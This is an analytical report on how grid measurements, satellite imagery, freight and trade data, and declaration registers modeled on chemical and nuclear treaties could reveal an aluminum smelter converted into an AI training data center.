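Energy in 15 minutes: 352 MW × 0.25 hours = 88 MWh

Over 15 minutes, the meters at a smelter drawing a constant 352 MW and a training site averaging 352 MW would both record 88 MWh, even though the training site's power had jumped up or down by 120 MW about 1,800 times. If the interval ended mid-cycle, the readings would differ by less than 0.01 MWh.

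The same effect limits every meter that averages. If a smooth swing repeats *f* times a second and the meter averages over *T* seconds, the share of the swing left in the readings is

|sin(π*f**T*) ÷ (π*f**T*)|.

| Averaging time | Share left of a swing at 1 Hz | Share left of a swing at 0.4 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 94% |
| 1 second | None | 76% |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% | At most 0.09% |

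Even a data center's own sensors can be too slow to show fast power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes rack sensors that average over one second, which would erase a 1 Hz cycle.

Data recorded every 15 minutes can still clearly show slower events, such as an arc furnace's batches or a bitcoin mine switching off when power prices rise. Training jobs also stop often. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. If a site ran one large job and a restart took ten minutes, each interruption would noticeably lower one or two readings. A smelter has little reason to lose a large part of its load for ten minutes several times a day, so a few weeks of 15-minute data might be enough to cast doubt on a claim that the site is a smelter. The evidence would be weaker at a site with many small jobs,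 because the others would keep running when one stopped.

Recording the training cycle takes a faster instrument. Transmission companies install phasor measurement units at some substations, and these typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. Since a recorder needs at least two readings per cycle, 30 a second is enough for anything slower than 15 Hz, including the main training cycle. These units are too slow for the faster ripples, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Waveform recorders, which sample thousands of times a second, can record those ripples, though many save data only when something goes wrong on the line.

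Faster recorders might also detect the change of equipment. Potline rectifiers distort the current at multiples of the grid's frequency, while modern server power supplies draw a much smoother current. Replacing one with the other should change the distortion at the substation even if the site draws the same power, but utilities would need a recording from before the conversion for comparison.

Engineers can misread a data center's load even with the right instrument. Cheerla describes about a year of phasor data from Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, that contained a 0.4 Hz variation in power. Engineers first took it for a stability problem after an outage, and only longer analysis showed that it was the work cycle of a data center load. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so that explanation should come to mind quickly there. An engineer looking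 at the records of an old smelter might take longer to think of it.

Outsiders rarely get data this detailed. Public figures in Texas are mostly hourly totals for whole regions. Grid Status expects Abilene to be large enough to stand out in them, and it found that crypto mines, data centers and electrified oil fields had already flattened the seasonal pattern of demand in Far West Texas. But Abilene is a new load in a region that used little power. Converting a smelter to a training site of the same size would replace one steady load with another.

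### What happened in Virginia in July 2024

A grid fault can reveal equipment that is hard to identify in normal operation. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, according to Power Magazine. Automatic switches kept reconnecting the line in case the problem had cleared, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. Cheerla counts six dips in about 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the lost load was "exclusively data center-type".

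The data centers left the grid because of how they protect their computers. When the voltage dips, a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over. Many of these systems count the dips and, after several in a short time, move the whole site to backup generators. Slides from NERC (2025) call this "3 strikes you're out". Generators usually have to run at least 20 to 30 minutes once started, so the site can't return to the grid immediately.

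Unlike a data center, a smelter can't switch its main load to generators, and potline cells that freeze during a long outage can take months to restart. If a supposed 400 MW smelter dropped its whole load after a distant fault and came back at full power three hours later, the utility would have good reason to doubt that it was still making aluminum.

The other difference is how the load responds to a voltage dip when the site stays connected. Server power supplies keep drawing the same power during a dip, so their current rises as the voltage falls. Cheerla describes a data center of about 200 MW, served by the New Mexico utility PNM, that stayed connected through a fault while the voltage at its switchboard fell by half and its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. A potline's rectifiers pass the lower voltage on to the cells, so the potline's power should fall at least in proportion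 to the voltage unless the controls compensate. Small dips are much more common than events like the one in Virginia, so a recorder at the substation might collect this evidence fairly soon.

Neither test separates AI from other computing. The Virginia data centers mostly ran ordinary cloud services, and bitcoin mines also cut their load during faults. Cheerla reports that ERCOT has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of large loads failed to ride through a fault. Crypto mining was involved in 28 of them, and none so far has involved a traditional data center. During a June 2025 fault, the current of two mines rose to 150–160% of its earlier level, much like a data center's. NERC (2026) separately reviews how mines respond to these dips. A mine that became an AI site might therefore look the same to a utility during a fault as it did before, whereas a converted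 smelter would look very different.

A site's response can also vary from one fault to the next. In May 2025 one Dominion customer dropped about 20% of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds. In June the same site dropped its entire load after a shallower but slightly longer dip, to 75% for 75 milliseconds. Some data centers have changed their settings since, so an old record may not match the current equipment.

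The disconnections are getting larger. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, called the one on July 22, 2026 the largest it had experienced. According to Cheerla, about 3,800 MW disconnected after a single fault that the line's protection cleared correctly. The first sites to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused others to disconnect. An earlier event, in February 2025, was about 1,500 MW according to PJM and 1,800 MW according to Cheerla. Grid operators now want data centers to stay connected. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said they "should not disconnect from the grid", and ERCOT followed its 2025 ride-through survey with a binding standard. If these rules work, disconnections will become a less useful clue, though the rise in current during a voltage dip should remain.

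The July 2026 event raised the frequency of the whole eastern grid to about 60.09 Hz, compared with the normal 60. Anyone could have measured the rise at a wall socket hundreds of miles away, but couldn't have told from it which sites had disconnected. In proportion, a 400 MW site would change the frequency by about 0.01 Hz, which is less than its everyday variation. A foreign observer with only a frequency recorder therefore couldn't find one converted smelter.

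Even a recorder at the site's own connection can't always show why its power draw dropped after a fault. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a site moving a fifth of its equipment to backup power can look identical to one whose computers all need a fifth less power, because in both cases the grid supplies 80% as much as before. Readings from just after the fault may help distinguish the two if the recorder is fast enough and the drop is large enough. Otherwise the utility needs data from the computers, which only the owner has.

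### Has anyone tested AI against heavy industry?

A search found no study that used grid data to distinguish AI data centers from smelters, steel mills or other heavy industry. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) comes closest, but it examines whether a site already known to be an AI data center is training a model or serving users.

Their method looks for the training cycle in the power drawn by the whole facility. It works in four steps:

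1. A meter outside the operator's control records the site's power for five minutes.
2. Software splits the recording into short pieces and measures how strong the variation is at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Because a training cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, the software looks for the strongest path that drifts gradually from one piece to the next. Sonar operators use the same technique to follow a ship's engine noise.
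4. If that path is strong enough, the software flags the site as training.

In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute recordings of AI serving. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Attempts to hide training weakened the signal, but the most effective made training considerably more expensive.

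A 1% error rate for each recording would still be too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an ordinary site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also test a full day's recordings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. That is much more practical, but the chance that a flagged site is really an undeclared AI site would still depend on how many ordinary sites inspectors monitored.

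The simulated data are the main weakness. The training cycles come from a published model rather than a large facility, and the researchers themselves chose the size of the fluctuations in serving. They also searched a narrower band than the 0.2 to 3 Hz that Choukse and colleagues measured. The searched band would have included the 0.4 Hz variation at Dominion, but not a job with a four-second cycle (0.25 Hz).

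For a converted smelter, the more important limit is that the method detects any regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other loads with a similar rhythm would trigger it. A potline probably wouldn't, because its power hardly changes within a second. An arc furnace's power varies at these frequencies, but randomly, so it might not produce a path the software could follow. Rolling mills, large compressors and mine hoists repeat their movements at regular intervals and could cause false alarms. Testing this would require high-speed recordings at the grid connections of several industrial sites, which utilities could make without access to the machines inside.

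Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe clamped around a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. An inspector would have to be inside the building to use such a probe, and could by then see from the racks that it was a data center.

More sites will soon have suitable recorders. Alalem Albustami and colleagues report that NERC has called on transmission companies to install disturbance recorders at computing facilities. Cheerla describes a rule at Southern Company, which owns utilities in the southeastern United States, that limits a large load's swings to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, almost exactly the range where training shows up. The company has to measure those frequencies to enforce the rule. But a utility will install these recorders at the customers it classifies as computing loads, so a former smelter would get one only if the utility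 already knew about the computers or monitored every large customer the same way. *Navigating the Unprecedented Energy Demands and Grid Reliability Challenges* (Korgel and Wu, 2025) quotes NERC's proposed definition of large loads, which could support monitoring every large customer because its examples include arc furnaces and manufacturing plants as well as data centers and crypto mines.

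## What satellites and trade data show when a site changes use

Foreign observers can't put a recorder in a Chinese substation, but they can buy satellite pictures of the plant next to it. If a smelter there switched to AI, the pictures should show new equipment for cooling computers, while freight, trade figures and heat from the old buildings should show that it had stopped making metal.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

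Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating a data center's power from satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling equipment around the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Together these distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. A smelter already has a substation, so only the cooling equipment and generators would be new at a converted site.

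The estimate takes five steps:

1. The analysts identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers are bigger blocks with a few very large fans.
2. They count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans. This takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.
3. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into the heat each unit can remove, in megawatts.
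4. The analysts multiply by the number of units and divide by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the power available to the computers.
5. They multiply by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google, or by 1.4 for most other owners, to get the power capacity of the whole site.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

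144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

which is within 1% of the estimate.

Most estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs it. The model's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, but that range overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers had already tuned it to the same values. Their more reliable figure is that 80% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the real capacity. At that accuracy, a site estimated at 400 MW would have a real capacity between about 290 and 560 MW four times out of five. An observer could use such an estimate to judge whether a converted smelter was big enough for a frontier training run, but not to check whether a declared 400 MW was really 450.

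The analysts can also get the type of cooling wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An observer of an unannounced site in China would have fewer documents to compare.

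The method doesn't work for a few designs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. Cooling equipment also indicates only the most power a site could use. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

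Epoch AI's catalog covers 96 data centers with 15.1 GW of power for computers. Koopmanschap and Barten, apparently using an earlier version, reported that the listed sites held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 45% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of chips and the other a share of computing capacity.

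The catalog favors the largest sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and is mostly American, so the missing 55% is not the share of AI computing that satellites can't find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China, but a named site is much easier to study than an unknown one.

### An automatic search, and what it was tried on

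Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier in 2025 that tries to recognize data centers automatically. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW floor for satellite detection on this experiment. They report that the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below that size. The missed sites they list were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, so the sample must have included only four data centers below 10 MW.

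"No misses" means little without the number of sites. Suppose a classifier finds all *n* sites in a random sample. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Sites in the sample, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW or a false-alarm rate, or say whether the sample included factories, smelters or data centers in converted buildings. Based on what they report, the program can recognize large data centers, probably ones built as data centers. To find converted smelters, it would also have to ignore thousands of ordinary plants. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, it would raise 1,000 false alarms in a region with a million industrial buildings.

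Building size also affects how much cooling towers stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a 10 MW AI site to be noticeable because its computers fit in about 2,000 square meters, while cooling towers usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A single smelter potroom can cover 30,000 square meters, so a few cooling towers beside it wouldn't look out of proportion.

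At 400 MW, though, the cooling equipment would be hard to overlook. The Omaha towers remove about 30 MW each, so the site would need 13 or 14 of them, or nearly 300 air-cooled chillers of 400 tons each (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). An aluminum smelter has little use for either, because it loses most of its heat through the building. A steel mill is harder to judge because it cools its furnaces and rolling lines with water and already has cooling towers.

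Scher and Thiergart think data centers may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and they suggest cooling as the main difference. They think images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. This second limitation matters less at a former smelter, where finding a large data center of any kind would be informative.

### Watching a known address

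Satellite images are more useful when the observer already knows the address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies a data center under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was already running.

The developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed soil at the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows much of the foundation still missing. The steel was only nearing completion around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

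Images let an outsider correct the company's account, but they wouldn't have revealed the project by themselves. A picture from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have belonged to almost anything. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, and weak for monitoring sites that have opened, because the outside changes so little. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual for now, a more cautious view than Clymer's result would suggest.

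Converted smelters are easier to search for than data centers on farmland, which could be almost anywhere, because a country has a limited number of smelters and their locations are usually public. Commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographing 100 smelters the size of the Hawesville property in Kentucky (about 3 square kilometers) once would cost about $4,500 at the lowest price, or $90,000 at $300 per square kilometer. Photographing all of Shandong province once, about 158,000 square kilometers, would cost about $2.4 million even at the lowest price. Minimum orders would raise the cost for the smelters, but photographing them would still be much cheaper than photographing the province.

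Construction would be harder to follow in a reused building than at a new site. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that analysts can look for, starting with site clearing, foundations and steel framing. A developer who refits an old potroom skips most of them, leaving mainly the cooling and electrical work. Analysts can sometimes also tell from exposed foundations how the rows of racks will run, but an existing roof would hide the foundations. Hawesville is easier to follow because TeraWulf is putting up new buildings there.

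At a former smelter, observers also lose the substation as a clue to the data center's power use, because it would only show how much power the smelter needed. A new substation is more informative. In Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that a new substation at Colossus was about 150 MW because it looked about the same size as one that the utility had labeled 150 MW. The utility's announcement gave the same figure.

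### What ends when a smelter stops

A smelter that makes 1.25 million tonnes of aluminum a year draws about 2 GW. Most of the figures below come from the chemistry of smelting. They show how big each change would be but don't measure how reliably an outsider would notice it.

Separating a tonne of aluminum from its oxide takes a theoretical minimum of a little over 6 MWh. Smelters use about 14 MWh, so more than half of their electricity becomes waste heat. Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. A 2 GW smelter therefore gives off about 1.1 GW of heat, while a data center drawing the same power gives off nearly 2 GW.

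A satellite can't measure that difference directly, because it records surface temperatures and most of the heat leaves as warm air. Masley, a blogger, similarly argues against claims that data centers warm their surroundings, saying that the hot spots in satellite data are the buildings themselves and the land around them stays at the same temperature.

The location of the heat can help show whether a site is a smelter or a data center. A working smelter should appear in thermal images as long, warm strips, one for each potroom, while a data center is hottest at its chillers or cooling towers. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters wide, and a potroom is perhaps 30 meters across, so the strips would blur into the ground beside them. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels, according to the Federation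 of American Scientists. Eight or nine of those would fit across a potroom.

Temperature changes over a day would not help much in telling a data center from a smelter. Scher and Thiergart suggest infrared images partly because data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range from morning to night, but a smelter would too, because its current hardly varies.

Steel mills that use arc furnaces are harder to judge from a single image. The example mill described earlier melts for 35 minutes of every 50, so an image taken at a random time has a 70% chance of catching it melting. If the furnace's heat is visible from outside, five such images of a mill running normally would all miss the melting only about 0.2% of the time. A longer run of cold images would more likely mean a shutdown, though not necessarily a conversion.

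Companies already sell satellite monitoring of metal plants. In 2019, the British company Earth-i launched an index that uses satellite images to judge which copper smelters are active. Commodity traders mostly need such an index to be right on average, but an inspector would need to know how often it is wrong about a single plant. Copper smelters are also an imperfect guide to aluminum smelters, because copper furnaces run hotter and the buildings look different.

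Freight may be the clearest sign. A smelter needs about 1.93 tonnes of alumina for each tonne of metal, so the 2 GW plant would receive

1.25 million × 1.93 ÷ 365 ≈ 6,600 tonnes a day.

A 2 GW aluminum smelter receives about 110 rail wagons of alumina a day, each carrying 60 tonnes, and ships out roughly 3,400 tonnes of metal. The racks for a 2 GW data center might weigh 18,000 tonnes, less than three days' worth of alumina, and once they were delivered the site would need very little freight. Someone counting wagons in the sidings over a few months should notice the drop.

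Trade data would show the change only if the smelter's alumina crossed a border. Aluminium Bahrain makes about 1.6 million tonnes of metal a year from imported alumina, so if it closed, about 3 million tonnes of alumina a year would disappear from the trade statistics of Bahrain and its suppliers. China refines most of its own alumina, so closing a Chinese smelter would barely change customs figures.

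Smelters also release perfluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases that form mainly during anode effects. Chip factories emit them too, but few other industries do. Monitoring stations track these gases, including one on the South Korean island of Jeju that picks up air from China. If a modern smelter releases 50 grams of the most common one, CF₄, for each tonne of aluminum, the 2 GW plant would emit about 60 tonnes a year. Closing it would cut world emissions of roughly 15,000 tonnes by 0.4%. Stations hundreds of kilometers away can estimate a region's emissions, but a change that small would fall within the margin of error. Instruments just downwind of the fence could probably detect it, but a foreign observer could rarely put them there.

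Production statistics have a similar problem. China's smelting capacity is about 45 million tonnes a year, and the whole plant accounts for less than 3% of that. A drought in a province that runs on hydropower could cause a drop of that size.

### Applied to Patel's smelter

Dylan Patel imagined China converting its largest aluminum plant, which he put at 5 GW, into a data center and building ten other mills to replace the metal. Five gigawatts is probably too high for a single smelter, so the table applies the figures above to a 2 GW plant.

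| Evidence | Working smelter | After conversion | Would replacement mills hide the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the potrooms | Long warm strips | Gone | No |
| Outdoor cooling | Very little | About 67 large towers or 1,400 chillers | No |
| Backup generators | Few | Up to about 670 of 3 MW each | No |
| Alumina arriving at the site | 6,600 tonnes a day | None | No |
| China's aluminum output | 1.25 million tonnes a year from this plant | None from this plant | Yes |
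| CF₄ measured from far away | About 60 tonnes a year | None from this plant | Yes |

If the new mills opened as the old one closed, national totals would stay level, and an analyst who looked only at those totals would miss the conversion. If they opened too early, output would rise, and if they opened too late, it would dip. The new mills would not change the evidence at the old site, where the trains would still stop coming.

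Patel's doubt that outsiders could tell seems too strong for a complete conversion of a smelter that size, provided someone is watching the site. An observer who saw cold potrooms and no alumina would know that the plant had stopped making metal, but owners also close smelters for ordinary reasons. Hawesville, for example, stood idle for more than three years before its sale. To identify a conversion, the observer would also need evidence that the site was still using power.

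Thermal images might show that a smelter site has changed use. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a satellite like HotSat-2 could detect heat from electrical equipment in substations. Transformers warm up when they carry a heavy load, so cold potrooms beside warm transformers would suggest that something other than aluminum production was using the electricity. A bitcoin mine would look the same, but it wouldn't normally have hundreds of backup generators. The idea is untested, and an analyst would want thermal images of several working and closed smelters for comparison.

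A partial conversion would be much harder to see. Closing one of five potlines would free up 400 MW for computing, enough for roughly 230,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents, depending mainly on chip efficiency. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.8 kW for each H100-equivalent at Abilene, before cooling and other overheads, and about 1.3 kW at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The other four potlines would still be hot, and alumina deliveries would fall by a fifth, as they might when aluminum prices were low. The main evidence would be the new chillers and generators.

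### Cloud, timing and small sites

Clouds block ordinary photographs and thermal images, which could delay detection by weeks but would rarely hide a whole conversion. Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places about every five days, or six times a month. If a site is under cloud 80% of the time and cloud cover is independent from one pass to the next, the chance of getting no clear view in a month is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Over five months, about as long as Galaxy's conversion at Helios took to become recognizable, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Cloudy days come in runs, so the true chances are higher, particularly in places like the Sichuan basin.

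In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu, which operates HotSat-2 and sells the monitoring service, advertises monitoring "regardless of weather" and claims to detect the date when a data center goes live. But thermal infrared light doesn't pass through thick cloud. Radar does, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends studying radar satellites for this purpose. Radar should show new buildings and rows of equipment, but not whether they are hot.

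The free images also lack detail. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 meters wide, which is enough to show a demolished potroom or a new building but not a chiller. Images sharp enough to show cooling fans cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and recent ones are harder to get than old ones. An observer might check the free images every month and buy a sharp one when something changes. That would work well at Hawesville, where the old plant is coming down, but less well where a building is refitted inside.

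Cooling equipment can also be absent or ambiguous. Google's data center in a former Finnish paper mill uses seawater and has no cooling towers, and a data center at a former smelter on a large river could use river water in a similar way. At other sites, the cooling equipment may serve another purpose, such as cooling a steel mill's furnaces.

Small size is more likely to hide a converted bitcoin mine than a converted smelter, since most smelters are far above Clymer's 10 MW. Epoch AI warns that it can miss data centers under 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings. The average American bitcoin mine draws 75 MW. Bitcoin mines already have banks of fans, and closing one doesn't interrupt metal shipments, so new chillers and generators may be the only evidence that a mine of that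 size has been converted.

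## Requiring every large electricity user to declare itself

It is much easier to check a claim about a site with satellite images than to find the site in the first place. An AI agreement could therefore require each government to declare every site above a power threshold, such as 100 MW, and give its address, size and main activity. The rule would be use-neutral, meaning it would apply whatever the site is used for, so an aluminum smelter and an AI data center would enter the same register.

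If the rule covered only data centers, a smelter's owner would have nothing to file before a conversion, and a dishonest owner could simply not file afterward. If the rule covers every large electricity user, the site is already listed as a smelter, so an owner who installs computers has to amend the entry or leave it false. Inspectors can check the entry by seeing whether the potrooms are hot and trains still deliver alumina.

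### How close the published proposals come

A search found no published proposal for a register of all large electricity users. The closest is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. The paper proposes that inspectors visit sites with unusually high power use, and suggests this could mean "sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters" to check that none has secretly become a data center.

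Inspectors would need a list of smelters to visit every one, which implies a declaration requirement for that industry. But the treaty's reporting duty covers only groups of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A smelter operator with no chips and one hiding them would both file nothing, so inspectors would learn very little from a missing report.

Scher and colleagues think electricity data would be easier to share with foreign inspectors than most intelligence, but Harack and colleagues worry that grid maps show an enemy what to attack. Both could be right, because a list of large customers reveals less than a map of the lines and substations that serve them.

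Other proposals focus on chips and the facilities that house them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which states report where their advanced AI chips are and keep them in a few kinds of facility, such as data centers and storage sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes audits of major data centers and surprise visits to suspicious facilities, modeled on chemical weapons inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compared, and their list of policy types does not include a register of electricity users.

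Scher and Thiergart give a good reason to prefer tracking chips, which are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate. A power register would mainly help find chips that the tracking missed or that someone bought before it began.

### Ordinary chemical plants on a weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to declare thousands of plants that make nothing forbidden. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, carries out the treaty's inspections. The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules, but it also covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because their "versatile production capabilities" make them relevant, according to UK government guidance (2016). A 400 MW grid connection is similarly versatile, since it can power a smelter, a bitcoin mine or an AI data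 center.

The treaty's rules for these plants, published in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, work as follows:

- A state declares every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.
- Each entry gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, and its output as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.
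- Inspectors choose sites at random by computer, weighted by geography and by what they know about each site.
- They give at least 120 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours.
- A state receives at most three visits a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. The cap also covers plants making chemicals on the third schedule.

States must declare some sites that aren't normally open to routine inspection. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a phosphorus chemical must be declared, but inspectors can't normally visit it routinely until it makes more than 200 tonnes. A power register could likewise require declarations from 50 MW and inspections from 100 MW.

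Two of the chemical rules would work badly for electricity. The treaty counts last year's production, so a plant that stood idle can drop off the list. A power register that counted last year's consumption would have omitted the Hawesville smelter while it was closed, even though its substation could still deliver 482 MW. The register should count connected capacity. The treaty also exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. A similar exemption in a power register would let a dishonest owner avoid declaring a site by claiming it belonged to the exempt industry.

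OPCW (2025) reports 200 industry inspections in 2024, of which 137 were at these ordinary plants. States have declared more than 4,000 such plants, so the average plant can expect a visit about once in 30 years. Visits are even rarer in countries with large chemical industries, because the cap on yearly inspections in a country reaches 20 at 340 sites and then stops rising. A country with 1,000 sites would have at most 2% of them inspected in a year.

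The treaty has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, in which one state demands a visit to any site in another at short notice. No state requested one in 2024, and Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place. Accusing another state is politically risky, and choosing sites at random avoids the need for an accusation. This is a good reason for an AI agreement to include routine visits rather than rely on challenges.

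Even states with nothing obvious to hide file declarations late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared relevant activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention for 2024, and 21 of them missed the deadline. Kuwait's declaration arrived 364 days late. At least in the first few years, a missing entry in a power register would therefore often be the result of late filing rather than an attempt to hide a data center.

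### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that more than 140 states have brought into force.

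The protocol expands what a state must declare to include uranium mines and factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts or zirconium tubes, even if they hold no nuclear material. A state must also describe the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see a location with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

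The chemical treaty is the better model for deciding which power users to list, because it bases declarations on quantity. The nuclear protocol is more helpful for sites that are only partly converted. If a smelter's owner had to describe every building on the property, a new hall beside the potrooms would have to appear in the next declaration. An analyst who saw chillers outside a building declared as a warehouse could ask about the discrepancy.

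The IAEA uses declarations to look for inconsistencies and asks for access when something doesn't fit. It isn't supposed to check every entry mechanically. Inspectors of large electricity users would have to work similarly, because most declared sites would be factories of no interest to them.

### Registers that governments already keep

The United States has already tried to survey bitcoin miners. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey asking 82 mining companies where their machines were and how much electricity they used. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, which owns the Rockdale mine, sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment period.

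A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey in February. The agency settled within about a week, agreeing to destroy the answers it had already received and start again with a normal comment period. The case shows that companies will fight an American register, and that a government can lose the data it has collected if it rushes the process. It doesn't show that a register would be illegal, because the dispute was mainly about procedure.

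The EIA already surveys factories and commercial buildings separately. Its manufacturing survey covers a sample of plants every four years and would include smelters, while data centers fall under its commercial buildings survey. A smelter converted to a data center would drop out of the first survey and might not appear in the second.

More recent American proposals focus on data centers. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill covering data centers with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI. New data centers would have to report their expected electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before opening. Existing ones would report every year, and the government would publish the results.

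If the bill passed, the owner of a former smelter who openly converted it to a data center would have to file about six months before the computers started, but an owner who never admitted to having a data center would not have to file anything.

A 2023 Texas law requires bitcoin mines in ERCOT's region to register with the state's utility commission if they need more than 75 MW and can interrupt at least a tenth of their demand. Owners report each site's location, ownership and power demand, and renew the registration every year. The requirement applies only to mines, so a site that switched entirely to AI would apparently disappear from the list at the next renewal. Riot's Rockdale site, which leases only a small part of its capacity for AI, would stay on the list as a mine. A regulator could learn about full conversions by asking why each site had left, but the rule doesn't seem to require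 owners to explain.

NERC, the grid reliability body, has drafted a definition of a large load that covers any commercial or industrial site whose demand or way of operating could put the grid at risk, whatever its business. Its examples include data centers, bitcoin mines, arc furnaces and hydrogen plants, so a converted smelter could meet the definition both before and after the change. But the definition has no megawatt threshold, and it doesn't by itself require anyone to report. A treaty would need such a threshold, since without one two governments could argue for years about whether a particular smelter endangers the grid.

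The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a common database. It also requires companies in any industry that use more than 85 terajoules of energy a year, an average of 2.7 megawatts, to run a formal energy management system.

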